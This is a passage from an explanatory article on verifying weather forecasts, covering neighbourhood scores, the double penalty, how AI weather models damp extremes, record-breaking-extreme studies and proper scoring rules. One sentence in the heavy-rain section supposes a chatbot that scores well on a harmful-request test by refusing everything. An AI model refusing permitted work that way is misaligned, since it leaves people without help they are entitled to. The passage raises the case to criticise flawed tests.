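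Forecast B contains no rain, so its transport distance is undefined. According to Gilleland, most if not all of the earlier distance measures fail when one map is empty. Some software assigns a very large distance in this case, but then a single rainy cell anywhere on the map can change the result drastically. This is a serious gap in a score for dangerous weather, because forecasting no rain on the day of a storm is the failure that matters most.

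### Scales, warping and the intercomparison project

Scale separation splits the difference between forecast and observations into components of different sizes, usually with a wavelet transform, which breaks a map into patches of doubling width. This gives a separate error for each scale. The FSS instead blurs both maps more as the neighbourhood widens, so its value at 100 km still includes all larger scales.

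Field deformation stretches and shifts the whole forecast map until it fits the observations, then measures how much stretching that took and how much error remains. Once the maps are aligned, an ordinary score such as squared error no longer counts displaced rain twice. But several ways of stretching the map may fit about equally well, and someone still has to decide how much stretching is as bad as a given error in the amount of rain. In extreme cases, the fitting can squeeze the rain into a ball or push it off the map.

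By the late 2000s there were so many methods that their developers organized a joint test. Gilleland, Ahijevych and colleagues (2009), in *Intercomparison of spatial forecast verification methods*, described the candidates, which they grouped into four families without a separate one for distance measures. They found that each gave considerably more information than traditional scores, but it was not clear which to use for which purpose. Ahijevych and colleagues then reported how the methods performed on artificial ovals of rain with known errors:

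| Error in the forecast | Neighbourhood | Scale separation | Feature-based | Field deformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place | indirectly | no | yes | yes |
| Wrong area | yes | indirectly | yes | yes |
| Wrong shape | no | no | possibly | yes |

"No" here means that the method didn't identify the error, though its score may still have dropped. The FSS distinguished the oval right beside the real one, which had skill at scales above 200 km (exactly how far it was displaced), from the oval much farther away, which had none at any reasonable scale. MODE measured both displacements perfectly but misclassified an oval of the wrong shape as a rotated one. The traditional critical success index did worst here. It was zero for every forecast except one that covered eight times too much area, which scored 0.11 because it was large enough to overlap the real rain.

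The project also compared the scores with human judgement by having about two dozen scientists rate real forecasts for nine days in 2005 on a scale from 1 to 5. They clearly preferred one model's forecast for 1 June, which got the shape of a long rain band about right, to its forecast for 4 June, which predicted a strong rain band that never came. Gilbert's second score, which corrects for chance hits, was below zero for both forecasts at 6 mm and above. By the FSS, the 1 June forecast was useful down to 60 km for light rain and 370 km for very heavy rain, while the 4 June forecast was not useful at any scale tested.

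Most of the other new methods agreed with the panel, though the ranking from one field-deformation score changed when the threshold moved from 1 to 1.5 mm. This is modest evidence for the new methods, because the detailed comparison covered only two days and nobody had told the scientists what counted as a good forecast. Several said afterwards that they had needed more guidance, partly because they had to give a single mark to a model that sometimes did well in one region and badly in another.

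### Over-prediction, blur and the 0.5 guide

The FSS can also be improved by making a forecast worse. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How Neighbourhood Scores Reflect Forecast Error*, rewrites it in terms of four quantities. Let *m* be the forecast's mean rain fraction divided by the observed mean, and *s* the same ratio for the standard deviation of the fractions. Let *r* be the correlation between forecast and observed fractions, and *C* the observed standard deviation divided by the observed mean, which shrinks as neighbourhoods widen. Then

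$$\text{FSS} = \frac{2(m + sC^2r)}{1 + m^2 + C^2(1+s^2)}.$$

A forecast with the right amount of rain and the right variability has *m* = *s* = 1. But if the other quantities stay fixed, the score generally peaks at an *m* above 1. With *C* = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, predicting 30% too much rain raises the FSS from 0.75 to 0.77. With no correlation, predicting 73% too much raises it from 0.50 to 0.58. The gain from overpredicting is therefore largest for the worst forecasts. The gain may differ in practice, because adding rain to a real map usually changes the variability and the correlation too.

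The ten-cell example shows the same effect. A forecast of rain in cells 3 and 5 predicts twice as many rainy cells as there were, and both are wrong. Its FSS at width 3 is 0.73, higher than A's 0.67, but at width 5 its FSS is 0.76, lower than A's 0.80.

The standard remedy, which Roberts and Lean already used, is a *percentile threshold*. Instead of asking where more than 4 mm fell, the forecaster compares the wettest 5% of the forecast map with the wettest 5% of the observed one. Both maps then have the same number of ones, and over-prediction brings no advantage. (The edges of the map need some care, because filling in zeros beyond them can bring back part of the bias.)

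A percentile threshold discards all information about whether the forecast had the right amount of rain. On 3 August 2004, the 12 km model placed the rain well but could not reproduce the highest totals. It reached the target at about 40 km with the percentile threshold. According to Roberts and Lean, a fixed threshold of 16 mm would have given it a low score at every scale. The wettest 5% of a map may also be drizzle on one day and a flood on another. For flood risk, a percentile score is safe to use only alongside a separate measure of how often the model predicts dangerous amounts. *RainAtlas* (2026), a dataset for AI models that add detail to coarse rainfall maps, uses fixed thresholds of 1 to 20 mm an hour, so its score takes account of rain amounts but is open to Antonio's objection.

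Percentile thresholds don't work for events that either happen or don't, such as lightning strikes. For these, Antonio recommends the Brier Divergence Skill Score, which compares the forecast with a fixed reference such as the long-term average. It belongs to a line of work that combines neighbourhoods with proper scoring rules, and over-predicting cannot improve a forecast's score.

Smooth forecasts still score better on both measures in many situations. With *C* = 1, a correlation of 0.5 and the right amount of rain, the FSS is highest when the forecast has 65% of the real variability, and the Brier Divergence Skill Score is highest when it has 50%. Under Antonio's assumptions, smoothing raises the FSS by about 0.02 and the Brier Divergence Skill Score by about 0.125. The FSS therefore considerably reduces the double penalty but doesn't remove it.

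The 0.5 guide is harder to justify. Over very wide neighbourhoods, every fraction approaches the average for the whole map, so any forecast with about the right total rainfall eventually scores well. Antonio and Aitchison found a forecast for East Africa on 15 March 2019 that reached 0.5 at a width of about 2,500 km, even though at that width it tended to predict more rain where less fell. They propose comparing each forecast's score with that of a random forecast with the same amount of rain at the same width. By that standard, the 15 March forecast had skill only below about 200 km. Another forecast from the same month beat the random one at every width but didn't reach 0.5 until about 100 km, so the guide can also be too strict.

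Even with these repairs, the FSS is still an average over the map. Suppose there are ten storms of equal size, far apart, and a model predicts nine perfectly and omits the tenth. The missing storm counts once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and the other nine count twice each in the denominator, so the FSS is 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95. In the region of the tenth storm alone, the score is zero. If the model had predicted the tenth storm but put it far outside the neighbourhood, the FSS would have been 0.90, so a model still scores higher by omitting a storm than by predicting it far from where it occurs.

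Researchers often also add these sums across many days before dividing, as *RainAtlas* does, so that dry days with dry forecasts don't inflate the score. But days with widespread rain then dominate the score, and a small violent storm hardly affects it. Calculating the score separately for each region would reveal a place where the model always fails, if enough storms occur there to distinguish a persistent failure from bad luck.

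## AI weather models and record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Developers train AI weather models by adjusting millions of parameters to get the best possible score on past weather, so any fault in that score ends up in the forecasts. Most early models used squared error, which rewards blurred forecasts that understate extremes.

A conventional, physics-based model solves equations for the motion of the air, which takes a supercomputer. GraphCast, a leading AI model published in 2023, does not use these equations. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the states at two recent moments. In one common version, each predicted state consists of about 86 million numbers. GraphCast extends the forecast to ten days by using each prediction as input for the next. AI models like this produce a forecast within minutes on a single graphics processor. They learn mostly from ERA5,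 ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979, which combines past observations with a physics-based model.

### Why squared error flattens forecasts

Because of the double penalty, a model can lower its squared error by fading out any storm it can't place exactly. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much fading pays. Measure the weather as a departure from normal, scaled so that its standard deviation is 1. If a forecast has standard deviation *s* and correlation *r* with the truth, its mean squared error is

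$$s^2 + 1 - 2rs.$$

This is lowest when *s* = *r*, as Goeber and Wilson also found, and the minimum is 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.5, a damped forecast with half the real variation compares with two others as follows:

| Forecast | *s* | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weather every day | 0 | 1.00 |
| Damped | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Realistic highs and lows | 1 | 1.00 |

The realistic forecast does no better than predicting normal weather every day. Yet it contains as much information as the damped forecast, because doubling the damped forecast's departures from normal would produce the realistic one.

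Damping does the most harm on extreme days. If the forecast and true departures from normal both follow a bell curve and have correlation *r*, then for a true departure of *y* the realistic forecast averages *ry* and the damped one *r*²*y*, so both shortfalls grow in proportion to *y*. With *r* = 0.5, on a day four standard deviations above normal, the realistic forecast averages two standard deviations above normal and the damped one averages one. Short-range temperature forecasts have much higher correlations, but even at *r* = 0.95 the damped forecast falls short by 9.75% of *y*, compared with 5% for the realistic one.

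The same arithmetic applies separately to weather patterns of each size. A trained model keeps patterns thousands of kilometres across nearly intact because they are easy to predict, but it weakens small ones. When Subich and colleagues trained a coarse version of GraphCast, the strength of predicted temperature patterns about 400 km long closely followed their correlation with the truth. The network first smoothed these patterns, then partly sharpened them as it learned to predict them. In five-day forecasts from the standard GraphCast, patterns 1,250 km long had lost a quarter of their energy, although the model's grid cells are less than 30 km wide.

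### A training score that doesn't reward damping

For patterns of one size, the squared error above can also be written as

$$(s-1)^2 + 2s(1-r).$$

The first term is the error in the pattern's strength, and the second is the error in its position. Because the second term contains *s*, a model can reduce it by weakening the pattern. Subich and colleagues replaced that *s* with the larger of *s*² and 1, so weakening the pattern no longer helps. With *r* = 0.5, the damped forecast now has an error of 1.25 and the realistic one 1.00. A forecast of normal weather every day has an error of 2.00.

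Retraining the published GraphCast with this score took about 26 days of processor time, compared with roughly a year to train a similar model from scratch. The model's reported effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures measure different faults, however, because the original model had too little energy in patterns shorter than 1,250 km, while the retrained one has slightly too much in patterns shorter than 160 km.

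Both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Over the summer of 2022, the two had equal errors in the position of tropical cyclones, but the retrained model did not have the original's additional bias toward weak storms. It also produced more realistic surface wind extremes, while temperature extremes were realistic in both versions. Subich and colleagues did not test whether the new score helps in weather unlike anything in the training data.

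### Records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record heat, cold and wind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Any later value beyond one of these limits counted as a record, so an unusually warm February day could be a heat record. They did not update the limits after 2017 because the AI models were not trained on later weather.

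The 2020 test data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The test covered 244,450 grid cells twice a day, so heat records made up about 0.09% of all cases. Even if a model's average squared error were ten times larger on heat records than elsewhere, they would contribute less than 1% of its total squared error.

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors at nearly all lead times. But HRES had the smallest errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in short-range forecasts and narrowed after about five days. Results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

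The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The AI models also predicted too few records, while HRES predicted about the right number, with slightly too many heat records at short range.

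A forecaster could try to correct a model that underpredicts extremes by raising all its forecasts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a multiple of each model's typical variation to its forecasts, which catches more records but also produces more false alarms. For any given share of records caught, false alarms made up a smaller share of HRES's predicted records than of GraphCast's, a difference that is harder to explain by damping alone.

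They also found that the AI models tended to predict records in the same places and at the same times, and concluded that the models make errors on the same events. If so, checking one AI model against another would catch fewer errors than it seems to. But accurate forecasts also agree with each other, so a positive correlation between forecasts is weak evidence of shared errors. A correlation between the models' errors would be stronger evidence.

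### Damping or a failure to extrapolate?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to the way AI models interpolate between past weather patterns, which makes their forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Physics-based models have no such cap because their equations also hold in new conditions.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome would underpredict extremes, and by more as the extremes get larger. The arithmetic above supports this, since a damped forecast falls short by a fixed fraction of the departure even without a cap. A hard cap would add a full degree of error for each degree beyond the old record, while damping would add less, and at the same rate on either side of the record. Because error would grow linearly beyond the record in both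 cases, linear growth alone is not enough to establish a cap.

The choice of reference data also affects the comparison. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues graded the AI models against ERA5, and graded HRES against ECMWF's own analyses, the estimates of current weather that HRES starts from. This is standard practice, and HRES still performed better when they repeated the test with operational versions of two AI models and graded everything against ECMWF's analyses. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, they found that all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when graded against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when graded against ECMWF's analyses. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so the finding about wind is more reliable.

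There were also far fewer independent events than records, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells and Zhang and colleagues counted each cell separately. They repeated the test with only the largest record per cell and month, which reduces the overlap in time but not in space. The main test had few or no records from South America, Southeast Asia and Australia, and it left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also cite a case that counts against a general failure to extrapolate, in which GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because its training data included similar storms in other regions.

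*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts misses and false alarms in 2022 for lead times of one to ten days. The group includes the lead author of the records study. The critical success index in the table is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat false alarm ratio | Heat CSI | Wind records missed | Wind false alarm ratio | Wind CSI |
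|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 0.27 | 62% | 62% | 0.23 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.24 | 90% | 36% | 0.09 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.23 | 91% | 68% | 0.07 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.16 | 96% | 76% | 0.04 |

HRES caught more heat records partly because it predicted them about 1.5 times as often as they occurred. A test restricted to observed records leaves out the resulting false alarms and so favours HRES. With false alarms included, its lead is small for heat but still large for wind. Each of these AI models missed at least nine out of ten wind records in 2022.

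### Models that forecast a range of outcomes

All of these AI models are deterministic, meaning they give one forecast for each starting point. Newer models produce an *ensemble*, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts, and their developers train them to match the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the average. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, because they learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 mostly contradict that prediction for temperature.

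*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat over land in 2022. A record counted as missed if it was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. ECMWF's ensemble missed 39–45% of records, depending on the lead time, while Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 missed 9–17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, so most of that gap came from errors that a weather service could fix. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and the AI ensembles still scored better when false alarms were also counted.

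These figures use ECMWF's analyses as the truth. ERA5 had 622,799 heat records that year and the analyses had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles' advantage largely disappeared, and at some lead times they did worse. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against these, the AI ensembles again beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but 50–52% of the records were hotter than any member of the AI ensemble forecast, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a station measures a single spot, while the models forecast for a whole grid cell.

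Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further beyond the record. They tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid, with ERA5 as the truth and records dating from 1979 to 2021. In two-day heat forecasts, the AI ensembles' tail errors were 18–34% smaller than those of ECMWF's ensemble at the old record and 55–62% smaller at two local standard deviations beyond it. For cold, the AI ensembles were also better in nearly every comparison. Results for wind were again mixed. One small AI model was consistently worse than ECMWF's ensemble, and two others were no longer better in ten-day forecasts of the most extreme winds.

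The AI models' large advantage on extreme heat came mostly from raising fewer false alarms, because ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often when judged against ERA5. Only 28 observed cases went that far beyond the record, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's errors were 18% larger than the ensemble's. Even when the threshold was the old record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record occurred. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but a user who most needs warning of unprecedented heat should look at the 28 cases separately.

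### Good hurricane tracks, weak winds

Hurricane tracks have been the clearest success for AI in dangerous weather. The US National Hurricane Center reported that in 2025 the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble was slightly more accurate at short range than the center's official track forecasts. NOAA, the center's parent agency, ranked the model first for Hurricane Melissa that year, considerably ahead of every other individual model. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September 2026 the model had beaten the official track forecasts and all other publicly available track guidance in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific.

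In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

These results are compatible with the damping of extremes. Winds on a scale of thousands of kilometres steer a hurricane, and AI models predict these winds very well. The strongest winds blow in a much smaller area near the storm's centre. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluates position and strength separately. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability to the storm's true position than ECMWF's ensemble did. But FGN and another AI model tended to underestimate peak winds at short and medium range,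 while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. A hurricane researcher quoted by Meszaros nevertheless ranked DeepMind's model among the best of 2025 for both path and strength. A model can tend to underestimate winds and still have smaller errors than its rivals.

Chalumeau and colleagues also show that an average over a small region can hide a failure. Tropical cyclones cover about 0.5% of the grid points in global simulations. The average errors of the AI models GenCast and FourCastNet 3 differed by only about 1% over the whole globe, but near cyclones GenCast's was 3–5% lower for most of the first nine days. Yet for roughly the first six days, GenCast underestimated peak wind by more than FourCastNet 3 did. A user who chose GenCast for its better regional score would therefore have had worse forecasts of the winds that destroy buildings.

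### Finding out where the errors are

The *SAFE* package compares accuracy between groups of places and covers 231 countries and territories. Its developer tested six AI models with 2020 data on air pressure patterns and on temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 km, and measured the gap between the groups with the largest and smallest errors for each model. These gaps widened rapidly in forecasts more than three days ahead, and removing statistical outliers did not change the pattern.

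In 12-hour forecasts, four of the six models did worst in low-income countries. In two-day forecasts, all six had larger errors in richer countries, and the difference kept growing in longer forecasts. *SAFE* treats this as a bias against rich countries, but its scores don't adjust for how changeable the weather is. Many rich countries lie in the middle latitudes, where temperatures vary much more from day to day than in the tropics, so the larger errors may only mean that temperatures there are harder to predict.

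Comparing two models at the same place largely avoids this problem. *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti, 2025) counts the grid points at which ECMWF's AI model had a smaller average temperature error than its physics-based model in summer 2025, and repeats the count for land, low-lying areas, richer areas and cities. The AI model had the smaller error at more than half of the points overall. In the northern hemisphere, its advantage was more common over flat land than over mountains, perhaps because weather stations are denser on flat land. Differences related to wealth and cities were weaker and seemed mostly to reflect the difference between land and sea. However, the method counts a tiny improvement as much as a large one, and a season's average can hide a disastrous forecast on a single day.

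*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) selects its test cases by disaster instead of by place. It covers heat waves, major freezes, outbreaks of severe storms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain) between 2020 and 2024. It grades forecasts against direct observations where possible and uses measures that matter to people on the ground. For a heat wave these include the warmest night, because people die when they can't cool down. A forecast can place the peak temperature up to a day early or late without losing credit, which avoids a double penalty for timing errors. The benchmark also includes ordinary days for temperature and severe storms, so that a model can't score well by always predicting disasters.

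Of three AI models, only ECMWF's beat HRES at every lead time in forecasting the highest temperature of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, and none beat HRES on the warmest night. All three did better than HRES on days with ordinary temperatures. For severe storms, the AI models generally outlined the danger area better than HRES during outbreaks but predicted too much risk on quieter days. Their wind errors when tropical cyclones reached land were larger than those of HRES throughout the Eastern Hemisphere. A single global score would have hidden nearly all of these differences. However, some categories contain few events, and the differences between regions may partly be due to chance.

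### Keeping famous events out of training

A test on the 2021 heat wave shows little about how well a model forecasts unprecedented heat if the model was trained on 2021 data. McGovern and colleagues chose the years 2020 to 2024 for their benchmark because developers have often left them out of training. Some recent models, however, were trained on all of ERA5, and McGovern and colleagues argue that developers should withhold those five years so that everyone has a common test.

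Zhang and colleagues note that AI models tend to do worse the further the test year is from the training years, and the years withheld from training contain some of the most useful examples of extreme weather in a warming climate. A weather service would want its working model to learn from those examples. It could train one version without those years for testing and another with them for daily use, but then it would not have tested the model it relies on.

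A more direct experiment removes one kind of extreme from the training data, retrains the model and measures how much worse its forecasts become. Zhang and colleagues cite such work on an AI model called FourCastNet, which forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included them. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments of this kind. Removing a single famous event is a weaker test because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, weather that breaks a record in one place may resemble past weather in another, and a model trained on the whole globe can learn from both places. To test a model on weather unlike any in its training data, developers would have to remove similar events everywhere, which requires deciding in advance what counts as similar.

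## Scoring heavy rain without rewarding false alarms

Comparing forecasters only on days when dangerous weather occurred favours those who exaggerate. Suppose storms occur on five days out of 100. A careful forecaster warns on eight days and catches four of the storms, while an alarmist warns every day and catches all five. The alarmist scores better on storm days alone because the comparison leaves out the alarmist's 95 false alarms and the careful forecaster's four. Similarly, a chatbot tested only on harmful requests could score well by refusing everything.

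*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem that arises when the public judges forecasters only after disasters. Forecasters who always predict a disaster then look better than honest ones. Experts can also be prosecuted after a disaster. When an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a trial over the failure to warn the public. The scientists were finally cleared in 2015.

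### Why honest forecasts look bad on extreme days

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated observations from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One third of the variance was predictable and the rest was chance. A perfect forecaster forecast the predictable part, while an "extremist" with the same information added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Mean squared error | All cases | Largest 5% of observations |
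|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The largest 5% of observations average about 2.06, of which only a third, 0.69, is predictable. On these cases the perfect forecaster therefore forecasts 1.37 too low on average, while the extremist forecasts 1.13 too high. If most of the variation is predictable, the perfect forecaster does better even on extreme cases, so the dilemma is worst for events that are hard to predict.

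It also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation between 1985 and 2011. When they kept only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter.

Wessel and colleagues found the effect in weather forecasting when they compared two products of the same physics-based system. For record-breaking heat in 2022, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, HRES, predicted higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases, and so had a much smaller error. They attribute this to the damping effect of averaging, not to better forecasting by HRES.

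### Proper scoring rules

A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when forecasters state what they believe. The simplest common example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes that the probability is *q* expects a score of

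$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. If the tester counts only the days with a storm, the score is always $(1-p)^2$, and the best forecast is 100% whatever the forecaster believes. The same happens with any proper score that a tester multiplies by a weight depending on the outcome. Forecasters then do best by exaggerating the outcomes with the most weight.

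These are the Brier scores for the 100 days with five storms:

| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% every day (the alarmist) | 0.950 |
| 0% every day | 0.050 |
| 100% on the eight warning days, 0% on the rest | 0.050 |
| 5% every day | 0.048 |
| 50% on the eight warning days, 1% on the rest | 0.030 |

The careful forecaster's yes-or-no warnings get the same Brier score as never warning. When every forecast is 0% or 100%, the Brier score is the share of forecasts that are wrong, so it has the same fault as Finley's percentage correct. The careful forecaster's warnings are right only half the time, and replacing each one with a 50% forecast gives a much better score.

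Rain forecasts also need to say how much will fall. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) calculates a Brier score for every possible amount *z* and adds them up:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz.$$

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of at most *z* mm of rain, *y* is the amount that fell, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The result is in millimetres and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single amount.

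### A threshold weight that keeps the dry days

Ordinary rain dominates the average CRPS because it is much more common than heavy rain. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* multiplies the squared difference at each amount *z* by a weight *w*(*z*). If the weight is 1 above 20 mm and 0 below, only forecasts about amounts above 20 mm count. The weight depends on *z*, not on how much rain fell that day, so every day stays in the sample and the score stays proper. Replacing every forecast or observed amount below 20 mm with 20 mm and then calculating the ordinary CRPS gives the same score.

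Suppose that 0, 10, 25 and 40 mm of rain are equally likely. An honest forecaster gives each a probability of 25%. An exaggerator forecasts 25 or 40 mm with equal probability, and a complacent forecaster forecasts 0 or 10 mm. Their threshold-weighted scores are:

| Rain that falls | Honest | Exaggerator | Complacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 mm | 2.19 | 8.75 | 0 |
| 25 mm | 2.19 | 3.75 | 5.00 |
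| 40 mm | 9.69 | 3.75 | 20.00 |
| Average on heavy-rain days only | 5.94 | 3.75 | 12.50 |
| Average on all days | 4.06 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

On a dry day, the honest forecaster's penalty is 0.5² × 5 + 0.25² × 15 ≈ 2.19, because the forecast gave a 50% chance of exceeding each amount from 20 to 25 mm and a 25% chance of exceeding each amount from 25 to 40 mm. The honest forecaster scores better over all days, even though the exaggerator scores better when only heavy-rain days are counted.

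A threshold-weighted score can still mislead when the test contains few extremes. If no heavy rain falls during the test, the complacent forecaster gets a perfect score of zero. Lerch and colleagues simulated samples of 100 observations from a distribution with frequent extremes, then compared a partly correct forecast with one that made extremes too rare. As they raised the threshold, the weighted score favoured the better forecast less often and the worse one more often. They concluded that weighted scores generally have little advantage over ordinary ones for detecting which forecast is better.

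However, the ordinary score can miss differences in how well forecasts handle extremes. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) cites an earlier comparison of meteorologists' temperature forecasts with those from an automated system. Mean squared error showed no significant difference, but a threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists were better at extremes.

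A weighted score also ignores everything below the threshold, so it can hide worse performance overall. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that, in two-day wind forecasts, the AI ensemble ArchesWeatherGen scored 18.9% better than ECMWF's ensemble on a threshold-weighted score for record winds, but 19.5% worse on ordinary CRPS, which covers all wind speeds.

### Neighbourhoods as small ensembles

The threshold-weighted CRPS does not remove the double penalty for slightly misplaced rain. Loveday and Hertneky combined it with a neighbourhood method called High-Resolution Assessment. They treated all the grid values in a rectangle around a weather station as equally likely forecasts for that station.

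Suppose 30 mm of rain falls at one station, but the model puts the storm over a second station nearby, which stays dry. With single grid values and a threshold of 20 mm, the model gets a penalty of 10 at each station, or 20 in total, while a forecast of no rain gets only 10. Now suppose each station's neighbourhood has nine forecast cells, two with 30 mm and seven dry. The forecast probability of 30 mm is then 2/9 at both stations. The penalties are 10 × (7/9)² = 6.0 where it rained and 10 × (2/9)² = 0.5 where it didn't. The total of 6.5 is lower than the penalty of 10 for a forecast of no rain.

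Loveday and Hertneky used this method to compare GraphCast, started from US weather analyses, with the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physics-based US model. HRRR's grid spacing is 3 km, compared with about 25 km for GraphCast. The test covered 973 daily runs from January 2022 to August 2024, starting in 2022 because GraphCast's training data ran through 2021. They checked forecasts of six-hour rainfall, up to 48 hours ahead, against rain gauges across the mainland United States.

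Each station's thresholds were the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of six-hour rainfall. Some stations' records were too short, so the percentiles came from ERA5, which tends to underestimate rainfall over the United States. An amount above the 99th percentile in ERA5 may therefore be less extreme at the gauge.

The ranking depended on the size of the neighbourhood:

| Values compared | All amounts | Above the 99th percentile |
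|---|---|---|
| One value from each model | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at all lead times |
| About 21 × 27 km: 63 HRRR values, one GraphCast value | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better only at short lead times |
| About 63 × 81 km: 567 HRRR values, nine GraphCast values | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better only at short lead times |

Above the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better in only one comparison, at six hours with the largest neighbourhood. Loveday and Hertneky suggest that HRRR's short-range lead may be due to the radar data it starts from, but they did not test this.

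GraphCast had the best score for heavy rain when single values were compared, even though it predicted heavy rain much too rarely. HRRR's rainfall amounts closely matched the range seen at the gauges. GraphCast's coarser grid does not fully explain its lack of heavy rain, because averaging HRRR's values over an area about the size of a GraphCast cell moved them only part of the way towards GraphCast's. A single value can't represent uncertainty about where the rain will fall, so understating the rain limits the double penalty.

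The middle row of the table is a lopsided comparison for the same reason, since HRRR has 63 values to express uncertainty and GraphCast has only one. The largest neighbourhood is fairer because both models can give probabilities, though GraphCast's still come in steps of one ninth. Loveday and Hertneky acknowledge that their results include the effects of grid spacing, and that comparing the models at a common scale would require putting both on the same grid.

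*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* also estimates how good each model could be if a meteorologist who knew its usual errors corrected it. To do this, it adjusts the forecasts using the same observations it then grades them against. HRRR was still better on heavy rain at six hours with comparable neighbourhoods. With the largest neighbourhood, GraphCast was ahead from 24 hours on, but not significantly. An earlier abstract, posted for journal review, reported this slight advantage, but the revised abstract omits it.

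### The dispute over selecting by forecast

Zhang and colleagues found that HRES beat AI models on record-breaking weather. They warned against relying only on errors measured on observed records, because selecting those cases could favour a model that predicts too many records. In their 2026 article, they therefore also compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors.

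Loveday and Hertneky had objected to the check in the 2025 preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025). They said it selected on forecasts as well as observations, and argued that this does not remove the dilemma. But the article describes selecting on forecasts alone. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Loveday and Hertneky dropped the explicit objection and wrote only that some recent studies of extremes still suffer from the dilemma.

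The objection rested on Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*. Taggart imagines a weather agency that will shut down forecasting system B unless it beats system A on heavy rain. B's developers see A's forecast before issuing their own. Taggart considers four rules for choosing which cases to score by squared error:

| Cases scored | How a developer can exploit the rule |
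|---|---|
| At least 20 mm fell | B forecasts the average amount expected *if* at least 20 mm falls |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm | B forecasts 20 mm when it expects that to beat A's forecast, so that the case counts |
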